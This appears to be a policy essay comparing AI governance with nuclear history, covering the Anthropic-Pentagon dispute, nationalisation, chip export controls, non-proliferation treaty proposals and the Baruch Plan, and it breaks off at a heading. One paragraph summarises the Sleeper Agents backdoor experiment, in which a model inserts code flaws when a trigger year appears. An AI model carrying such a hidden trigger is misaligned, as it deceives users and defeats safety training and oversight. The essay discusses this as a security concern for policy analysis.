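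In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), but the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

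An AI company keeps some control over how customers use its model, because it trains the model to refuse certain requests, updates it and often runs it on its own computers. The Manhattan Project's scientists had no such control over the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use it on Japan unless he had first published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Groves made sure the petition did not reach the president in time. The Army already had the weapons, and no scientist could change how they worked.

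The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights. A general cannot rely on a tool that might not carry out an order. Anthropic can reply that a company may choose what it sells, and that officials were free to buy from someone else, which they did. That freedom also lets officials exclude an unsuitable supplier from a contract. Labelling Anthropic a security risk goes further, because other defence contractors then have to keep its products out of their work for the Pentagon. Like the Oppenheimer board, the government used a security judgement in a dispute that was largely about policy.

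### The argument over nationalisation

Supporters of nationalisation can cite both disputes in their favour. The government already decides who gets some models, but it does so through letters and private meetings. If it owned the laboratories, Congress could write rules for who controls them, as it did for the bomb in 1946, and no company could bargain over military use. The public would receive the profits as well as bear the risks. A government-owned laboratory would also have less reason to rush out a model to please investors.

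Sacks has mocked laboratories that compare AI to nuclear weapons, saying they are inviting the government to take them over. He has a point, because a company cannot easily argue both that its product might kill millions and that the state should leave it in private hands. But nuclear law has allowed a compromise since 1954, with private companies running reactors under licence while the state keeps the bombs. Anthropic's proposal is closer to that compromise than to the Manhattan Project.

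Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, has a more basic objection to government control. He has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that they will do serious harm. On this view even licensing is a mistake, because officials blame themselves for accidents but never see the inventions they prevented. The history of nuclear power gives him some support. American utilities ordered very few new reactors after the 1970s, although high interest rates and weak demand for electricity also played a part. His principle suits technologies whose failures are small enough to correct, but it is much less convincing for an AI model whose first serious failure might cause a pandemic.

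A takeover would also give one government great power over its own citizens. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, access to a new model before an election. His example concerns the present informal system, but government ownership would make such favours easier unless Congress wrote strong protections into the law. The Atomic Energy Commission treated Oppenheimer unfairly even though it had five members, a statute and a congressional committee overseeing it.

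### What a takeover would cost

In 1942 the US government was the bomb's sponsor and only customer. No plutonium business existed when Groves hired DuPont, so he wasn't taking one away from anyone. AI companies, by contrast, grew on private money, sell worldwide and have shareholders whose property the Constitution protects.

The president could not take over the AI companies without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress. If Congress authorised a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would require fair compensation. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and its shares have risen by roughly a quarter since. Basu cites a report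 that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost about $3.6 trillion, or half of what the federal government spends in a year. The Manhattan Project cost a little over $40 billion in today's money.

The purchase price would be only part of the cost. Customers and investors now pay for the data centres. If the government closed the public service to protect the technology, it would lose that money and cut off everyone who relies on the service. If it kept the service open, it would be running a huge consumer business while trying to guard a weapon. A golden share or a licensing law would give the state a veto over dangerous releases for a tiny fraction of the cost.

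The government can take over a company's weights, chips and buildings, but the staff can resign. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and the company let it lapse. Wartime patriotism and fear of Hitler kept physicists at Los Alamos, and the Army could also assign drafted technicians there. Most of the senior scientists returned to their universities within a year of the war's end.

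Some AI researchers would stay, especially if they believed that a rival state was close behind or that a public laboratory would be safer. Others would leave because they objected to military work, could not get a security clearance, or would not accept a government salary after holding shares worth millions. Nobody has good evidence on how many would stay. The model's weights would still work without them, as the bombs did without the physicists. But at the pace of progress METR has measured, a government that seized a model would fall far behind its competitors within a year unless enough of the people who built it stayed to train the next one.

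## Denying the technology to other states

Licences and takeovers bind only a government's own companies. To keep a technology from another state, a government can refuse to share it, persuade other suppliers to refuse as well, or offer that state something in return for forgoing it. The United States began by refusing to share the bomb, and the first country it refused was Britain, which had helped build it.

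### Shutting out an ally

Britain led the science at first, but by late 1942 the American project was far larger, and its leaders saw little to gain from sharing. In January 1943 they limited what they told the British to information that Britain could use during the war. Churchill complained for months, and on 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it on anyone else or giving anyone else information about it. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial use Britain could make of the work after the war.

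About two dozen scientists then went to Los Alamos as the British mission. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. But both agreements were secret, Roosevelt died seven months later, and officials could not find the American copy of the second one. Congress knew of neither when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made it a crime to give weapons information to any foreign country. Brien McMahon, the senator behind the Act, later told Churchill that he would not have excluded Britain if he had known about the agreements.

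The cut-off strengthened the case for a British bomb. In October 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain needed one with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and a small group of ministers approved the project the following January. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain exploded a plutonium bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952, less than six years after the decision.

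Exclusion probably delayed Britain by a few years and cost it a good deal of money, because British scientists had to repeat work Americans had already done. It did little for secrecy, since Fuchs had passed on the main secrets of the plutonium bomb before the Act became law. It also kept knowledge about safety from the British. In October 1957 a British plutonium reactor at Windscale caught fire while its operators were heating the graphite to release energy that had built up inside it. American engineers had studied that effect at Hanford, and a normal exchange of information might have helped the British handle it.

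The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the US government decided that it needed its allies' scientists. In July 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs again, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Britain had just tested hydrogen bombs and was the only country that qualified. The condition rewarded an ally for building the weapons that withholding designs was supposed to prevent. France got no such help and tested its own bomb in February 1960.

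Canada also took part in the wartime project and had a working reactor by 1945, but it never built a bomb. It differed from Britain mostly in motive. Refusing to share the technology can't remove a state's motive to build a bomb and may strengthen it.

### The bargain of 1968

By the end of 1953 three countries had the bomb. Eisenhower told the United Nations on 8 December that America's monopoly was over and that the weapons would spread, according to The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025). His "Atoms for Peace" plan offered other countries help with reactors, fuel and training, under an international agency that would make sure they used it peacefully. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. The United States helped dozens of countries, including Iran and Pakistan, to get their first reactors. The plan gave Washington some influence over their programmes,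 because a supplier can attach conditions to its help, but it also taught them many of the skills that a weapons programme needs.

A treaty took another decade. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, which both expected the bomb to spread, became tacit partners and began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. Its terms work as follows:

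1. Any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep its weapons. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so.
2. Those five may not give the weapons to anyone or help others to make them.
3. Every other member gives up the right to make or acquire them, and lets the IAEA check all of its nuclear material.
4. In return, these members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that have the technology promise to help them with it.
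5. All members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.
6. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

The checks, known as safeguards, are a form of bookkeeping. A plant reports its nuclear material, and inspectors measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. For each accounting period they calculate

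missing material = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is never exactly zero, because measurements contain errors. A large plant may extract 8 tonnes of plutonium from used fuel in a year. An error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore rely on cameras and seals as well as the accounts.

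Starting in 1974, exporting countries also agreed on "trigger lists" of equipment that they would sell only if the buyer accepted safeguards. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the United States also pursues agreements with nearly 50 countries to supply reactor fuel in return for a promise not to enrich uranium.

### Four countries that tested it

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water. Both relied on India's promise of peaceful use, with no inspections to enforce it. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and exploded a device on 18 May 1974, calling it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened the rules on sales, but India already had the reactor,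 the plutonium and the trained staff.

Pakistan showed how a buyer could get around export-control lists. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor that developed centrifuges for enriching uranium, and returned to Pakistan in 1975 with the designs. His agents then bought parts from European firms, often legally, because the lists covered complete centrifuges but not many of their components. Britain found in 1978 that a British firm had sold Pakistan inverters, which control a centrifuge's speed. It added inverters to its control list, but the first batch had already been shipped.

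American officials knew a good deal about Pakistan's nuclear weapons program, but they kept sending the country aid during the 1980s because they needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, warn that great powers tend to overlook violations by friendly states. Pakistan tested bombs in May 1998, two weeks after India tested again. Khan's network had meanwhile sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and it operated until 2003.

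South Africa enriched its own uranium and built six bombs by 1989. A Soviet satellite spotted its desert test site in 1977, so Emery-Xu and colleagues go a little too far in citing it as a state that armed itself entirely undetected. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme as the Cold War was ending and the apartheid government was preparing to give up power. South Africa dismantled the bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted in 1993 that it had built them. The treaty gave South Africa a way to prove it had disarmed, since inspectors could compare the enrichment plant's records with the uranium that remained, but it did not cause the decision to disarm.

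North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea then announced that it would leave the treaty, suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, and finally left in January 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had detected the cheating, but other governments could not agree on how to make North Korea stop.

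### Fewer nuclear states than officials expected

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. Around the same time, according to Asterisk, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973.

| Country on McNamara's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Probably had bombs by 1967, but has never confirmed it |
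| India | Exploded a device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998 |
| South Africa | Built six bombs and dismantled them |
| Sweden | Gave up its weapons research and joined the treaty in 1970 |
| Australia | Joined in 1973 |
| West Germany | Joined in 1975 |
| Japan | Joined in 1976 |

Four countries already had the bomb, so McNamara's forecast implied up to twelve nuclear states by 1973, but there were six. There are now nine, including Pakistan and North Korea, which he did not list.

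The Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains why nuclear weapons did not spread further. McNamara was counting countries that could build a bomb, and several of them did not much want one. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American protection. In the 1970s the United States forced Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on it for defence, to drop their weapons work. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite historians who think that the United States gave non-proliferation the same priority as rebuilding Europe. Without that effort, the treaty would probably have achieved much less.

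McNamara also expected the cost of a bomb to fall by a factor of two to five, so that many more countries could afford one. Ho estimates that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls tenfold each year. If that is right, the compute needed falls fivefold in a little over eight months.

### Chip controls, tightened and loosened

American policy on chip exports to China has changed direction several times. *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026) and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* cover most of the changes.

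| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Lowers the limits after Nvidia designs a chip for China, the H800, that just meets them |
| January 2025 | Biden announces the "AI diffusion rule", with limits on sales to most of the world |
| April to July 2025 | Trump stops sales of another chip made for China, the H20, then allows them again |
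| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States |
| January 2026 | Commerce starts to consider H200 licences case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The diffusion rule was the closest the United States came to a worldwide system of controls. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, describe it as an attempt to simultaneously control the technology, promote American products and gain leverage for deals with individual countries. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it.

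These reversals would make little sense for plutonium, but chips are a huge export business. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to keep the controls loose, arguing that American sales abroad would help hold back Chinese competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected such lobbying, writing that firms that want to sell to excluded countries will always try to weaken a non-proliferation system.

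Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of US-licensed H200-generation chips in the third quarter but has now stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story from 18 November.

### Renting what China cannot buy

A Chinese company that is barred from buying a chip could still rent one in another country. TechSpot reports that Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology firms.

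The rule that took effect on 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to stop this by restricting shipments of chips according to who will use them. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it sells significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. AI news sites have described the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is not quite right. By controlling shipments instead, the rule avoids most of the legal trouble that Commerce ran into with Anthropic's models in June, when it seemed to treat the use of a model as an export.

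The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which Commerce does not regard as a comparable threat. Unless the buyer is American-owned, the rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the rule makes it harder for chip factories abroad to accept designs from companies that the US government has not approved.

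The November rule treats some friendly countries as suspects. Singapore had joined Pax Silica, which the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes as the latest of several American-led coalitions on AI supply chains. Less than a year later, Singapore appeared on the list of five. Its companies can still apply for licences, so the exclusion is much milder than Britain's in 1946. But a partner that Washington may restrict at any time has a reason to buy some of its chips elsewhere.

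According to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), Nvidia announced on 30 November that it will require companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered senators' questions about smuggling. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was similarly created after India's 1974 nuclear test, to fix export controls that had already failed.

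### What the chip controls have achieved

Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had always been the ban on advanced chips, not money. China's small share of the world's AI compute is consistent with their account.

Despite the controls, the best Chinese models are now only some months behind the American ones. DeepSeek trained the base model for its January 2025 reasoning model on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits. Those limits did not cover everything a buyer needed, just as the centrifuge lists had not covered everything Khan needed.

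AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips have reached China, though nobody knows the exact number. If these chips use as much power as H100s, there are about 1.2 million of them, with 15 times the computing power that Epoch AI found at Huawei's Horinger site. Their computing power could be higher, because newer chips do more with each watt. If the estimate is right, American controls have let through many more chips than the smuggling cases that reached the courts suggest.

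The November rule may have more effect, at least on rented chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the customers the rule covers. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese companies may train their models in China and use foreign data centres only to run them. American officials would then see less of the training, which is the activity that a government worried about dangerous models most needs to watch.

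The effect of the controls is hard to separate from what would have happened anyway. China was funding its own chip industry years before 2022, so Huawei's progress is not simply a response to American policy. Without the controls, Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought far more Nvidia chips, and they might now be level with American companies or ahead of them. The controls have limited how much AI China can build and run, but they haven't kept any particular ability out of China for long.

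### American companies adopt Chinese models

Some AI technology now flows from China to the United States, although policies of denial are based on the assumption that technology flows out of the leading country. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026), both start-ups and large firms choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. The article's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor.

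The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

A company that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own computers without sending any data to China. The harder problem is behaviour that a developer could hide in the weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could do this, but it is not evidence that any Chinese company has.

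American companies can save money by using cheap Chinese models, a problem with no equivalent in nuclear non-proliferation. These models also weaken chip controls, because a country that can download a good model has less need to train one. But a ban on federal use of Chinese models would be easier to enforce than a ban on chips, since contractors want the government's business and can tell it which models they use.

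### Two proposals for an AI version of the treaty

Chip controls on their own resemble the US refusal to share nuclear technology in 1946 more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because excluded countries get nothing in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 2022 chip controls as the beginnings of a non-proliferation system and proposes turning them into a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Two earlier proposals give more detail about what excluded countries would receive.

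O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, starts from the fact that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. They would make three promises and invite most other states to join them:

- **Regulation at home.** Each member would hold developers of frontier models to common safety standards. Models without dangerous abilities would fall outside the agreement.
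- **Shared benefits.** Countries that gain most from AI would help the others, with subsidised access to models, computing capacity, training or cash.
- **Non-proliferation.** Members would keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous weights from states outside the agreement.

The promised benefits give states a reason to accept regulation, and the threat of losing access to chips gives them a reason to keep complying. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. He proposes that the body write standards and send inspectors, while member states enforce the rules and review one another.

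He also warns that careless sharing could let a state leave the agreement and keep what it received, as India did with its Canadian reactor. Access to a model on a company's servers is safer to share in this respect, because the company can withdraw it but cannot recall chips or weights.

Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a looser arrangement called NPT+. A few great powers, including China, would have advanced AI, agree among themselves on norms for its use, and compensate other states with economic help and access to finished systems. O'Keefe's agreement would begin with democracies, though he leaves open whether China might join.

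NPT+ is attractive because it would place few demands on the strongest states. They would not have to open their laboratories to inspectors, because the system would mainly track goods that cross borders. Cheating would also matter less, because the tenth state to get a powerful weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first. An agreement aimed at latecomers can therefore survive some violations. Governments could track chips by keeping an up-to-date ledger of who owns each one. This would avoid the measurement errors of plutonium accounting, but it would not show what a chip is doing.

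Emery-Xu and colleagues say that NPT+ would be enough only if the reward for taking risks levels off. That happened with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, another thousand warheads added little, and the two countries could agree to limits. If each more powerful AI system keeps offering a large advantage, the great powers will go on taking risks themselves, and denying the technology to other states will not prevent the great powers from causing a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to know whether the reward will level off for AI.

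### The case against a nuclear frame

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, reject this approach entirely in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They call the nuclear system an export cartel, which works only if its members control something everyone else needs. They argue that AI offers nothing comparable to control, because companies smuggle chips, Chinese factories will catch up, and developers keep finding ways to use fewer chips.

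They add that AI is useful nearly everywhere, while the most important use of nuclear technology is a weapon. An old AI model also has little military value once rivals have better ones, whereas even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technologies that everyone already has.

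O'Keefe's proposal answers part of this, because it covers only models with dangerous abilities and leaves other models to each country. Vermeer's RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), makes a similar distinction. He thinks nuclear-style control may suit AI that could do broad harm, takes large resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he looks to the rules on genetic engineering as a model.

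The cartel argument also overstates how tightly nuclear technology was controlled. Uranium is common, and Pakistan built its centrifuges from parts that European firms were willing to sell. Nuclear controls, too, mostly bought time. Kahn and Horowitz accept that chip controls can buy time, and say that what matters is how a government uses it.

Some AI abilities are also more like an old atomic bomb than an old aircraft carrier, because they stay dangerous as technology advances. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen will still be a threat in ten years unless defences against the pathogen improve. Kahn and Horowitz wrote in June 2025 that it was uncertain whether such dangers were real. A Chinese open-weight model has since broken into several versions of Firefox, so at least the danger to computer security is no longer hypothetical.

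The strongest objection to applying nuclear non-proliferation to AI is that far more states want AI than wanted nuclear weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, Sweden and Australia gave up the option of building nuclear weapons, which few of their citizens missed. Almost every government and large company wants AI, and most of the chips that a non-proliferation system would restrict do harmless work. A state that lost access to those chips would lose their everyday benefits, so it would have a much stronger reason to cheat or find another supplier.

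Aviation standards work because every country wants its planes to land safely, but a government that hopes to win an AI race may prefer to skip the safety tests. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest a way to combine the two approaches. An international body would certify each country's rules on AI, and members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries the inputs for it. Like the aviation system, this would set common standards, but it would also restrict trade with countries that ignored them.

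### Why a rival would sign

Hatz summarises an objection from Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, who compared the 1968 treaty with the failed American plan of 1946 for international control. They think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have preserved America's nuclear dominance, and that no rival will regard an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from limiting the number of nuclear states. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

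The treaty did lock in the lead of its five nuclear powers, and almost every other state eventually signed it. That is the best reply to Boudreaux and colleagues, but only a partial one. The states that accepted a lasting disadvantage were mostly weaker ones that had a protector or no enemy to fear, and the Soviet Union was among the five powers that kept their lead. An agreement among democracies to deny chips to China would put a great power at a disadvantage. O'Keefe concedes that his plan would be much weaker if China did not join and learned to make its own advanced chips.

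NPT+ avoids this problem by including China, but American chip controls make it harder to arrange. Washington would have to treat China as a partner in excluding other countries rather than as the main country to exclude. The historian Niall Ferguson wants something similar. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) calls for a new détente based on AI arms control and points out that the Cold War agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis. If he is right about the parallel, the two governments may need a bad scare before they agree.

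### Haves and have-nots

India refused to sign the NPT because it allowed five states to have the bomb and no others. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister who soon became foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Many countries that did sign complain that the five have kept their weapons for more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. O'Keefe notes that some poorer countries were also disappointed by the promised help with peaceful nuclear technology.

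An AI club could divide the world more deeply than the nuclear club did, because AI affects wages, medicine and schools as well as war. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that NPT+ probably cannot avoid this. But they argue that the cost of frontier models already makes small countries dependent on large ones, and that a treaty could at least guarantee small countries a share of the benefits. They also cite research suggesting that such guarantees can persuade weaker states to drop out of a race, which would make the race less dangerous for everyone.

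The guarantee would have to be credible, and the United States damaged its credibility in June 2026, when Commerce's letter to Anthropic cut off customers around the world from two models within hours. A government that remembers this will hesitate to give up its own AI plans for access that Washington can switch off. It can also download a Chinese model for free and keep it permanently. O'Keefe foresaw in 2024 that his agreement would have to compete with Chinese offers of technology on easier terms. To win, its members would have to offer models clearly better than the free ones and give up some of their power to withdraw them, even though that power makes the models safe to share.

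## Barring everyone: international ownership and bans

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons. An earlier American proposal, made in 1946 when only the United States had them, would have banned them for every country. An international authority would have owned the uranium mines and nuclear plants, and the United States would eventually have given up its weapons. Some people now want a similar authority to build advanced AI, with everyone else barred from building it. Others want to ban superintelligence for everyone, including their own governments.

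### Why inspection was not enough

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee that included Groves, Bush and Conant, led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. The committee handed the work to five consultants: Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. After about seven weeks of almost full-time work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

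They had started with the obvious plan, in which every country promises not to build bombs and inspectors check. They unanimously rejected it, for four main reasons:

- Making fuel for power stations and making it for bombs involve much the same work. Inspectors would often have to judge a country's intentions.
- Inspectors would need to know as much as the people they inspected. They could not search for a plant that worked on a principle they had never heard of.
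- The job would take huge numbers of able people and bore them. One estimate put 300 inspectors in a single uranium enrichment plant, where they would have to question staff of every rank.
- A country that suspected a neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start a secret project of its own.

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still operate power stations with fuel from the Authority, under licence and inspection. No country could lawfully have its own enrichment plant, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove what it was for. The Authority would also do its own research, which would attract good scientists and keep its inspectors up to date.

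*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that, if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have a great advantage. The plan also relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a weapon, which experts at the time wrongly thought possible.

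The plan for international control depended on uranium. Barnard and colleagues wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or some other common material. Controlling chips would be a weaker way to control AI, because developers need fewer of them each year to reach a given ability.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Andrei Gromyko answered with a Soviet plan five days later.

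| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority runs the dangerous plants, and private firms can mine and refine | Countries keep them |
| First step | The Authority takes over raw materials, then plants | A survey of uranium and other resources, including the Soviet Union's | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
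| Punishment | Other countries get early warning and decide how to respond | "Immediate, swift, and sure" punishment, possibly atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own law |
| Veto in the Security Council | Left open | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch fought hardest against the veto, which would have let the Soviet Union block its own punishment. Acheson and others thought the issue hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval, and that a vote would not help if they were unwilling to fight.

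The order of steps mattered more. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: the Americans did not know how far its research had progressed or how much uranium it had. The survey would make the Soviet Union reveal both, while the United States kept its bombs and could still walk away. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since it required the Americans to disarm before anyone had checked the Soviet Union.

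In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood that their abstentions had ended the plan's chances.

### Rival explanations of the failure

One explanation is that Baruch was to blame, because he made a generous plan harsher and then won so much American public support for its least useful feature that he could not compromise on it. Some historians think he meant the plan as propaganda from the start.

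Another explanation is that neither government wanted an agreement. The American army was shrinking, and officials saw the bomb as their main defence of Western Europe. Many also expected the American monopoly to last for years. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

A third explanation would hold even if both governments had been sincere. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have opened the Soviet Union to foreigners who might report on its defences. Stalin regarded that as a mortal danger, and any inspections he could tolerate would have missed too much.

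Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes could have defeated the plan, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. Their case is good, though they admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side and that this is a single episode. Their conclusion also weakens the hope that a better-written proposal would succeed for AI where Baruch's failed for the bomb. If the third explanation is right, negotiators first need a way to verify a rival's compliance without learning its other secrets.

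The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and contrasts it with the arms-limitation agreements that the two superpowers reached in the 1970s. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The IAEA's creation supports that view, because governments agreed to create an agency with much weaker powers than Baruch's proposed Authority.

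### One laboratory for the world

The closest AI equivalent of the Authority is a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its members would ban all work on advanced AI outside the consortium and share the benefits. Other developers could still work on narrow systems. The three did not try to explain how governments would come to accept the plan.

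Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, described the institutions in more detail in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Every member state would sit on a council. A smaller executive board would include the major powers as permanent members with vetoes, and the council would elect the other members by a two-thirds majority. An international commission would set limits on training. Only a joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, could train models above the highest limit.

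This solves the same problem the Authority was meant to solve. If only one laboratory may do giant training runs, nobody has to work out why a company is doing one, and the laboratory's researchers would know what to look for elsewhere. But the 1946 fallback of dividing the Authority's plants among countries would not work for a model, because a model is a file that can be copied. If GUARD broke up, a country that had secretly kept the weights would have the whole model, and the only way to restore the balance would be to give every other country a copy too.

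The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, raises two further problems in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Within a country, a regulator can approve aircraft without building any, and manufacturers keep competing. Rival powers have no neutral regulator. To judge whether an American model was safe, an international body would need American training secrets, and Washington would expect the body's Chinese staff to pass them to Beijing. A joint laboratory would avoid this problem by sharing the secrets from the start, but the leading country would lose its lead and one organisation would control the world's most powerful AI. Carlsmith counts this concentration of power among his main worries about international restraint.

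### Four versions of a ban

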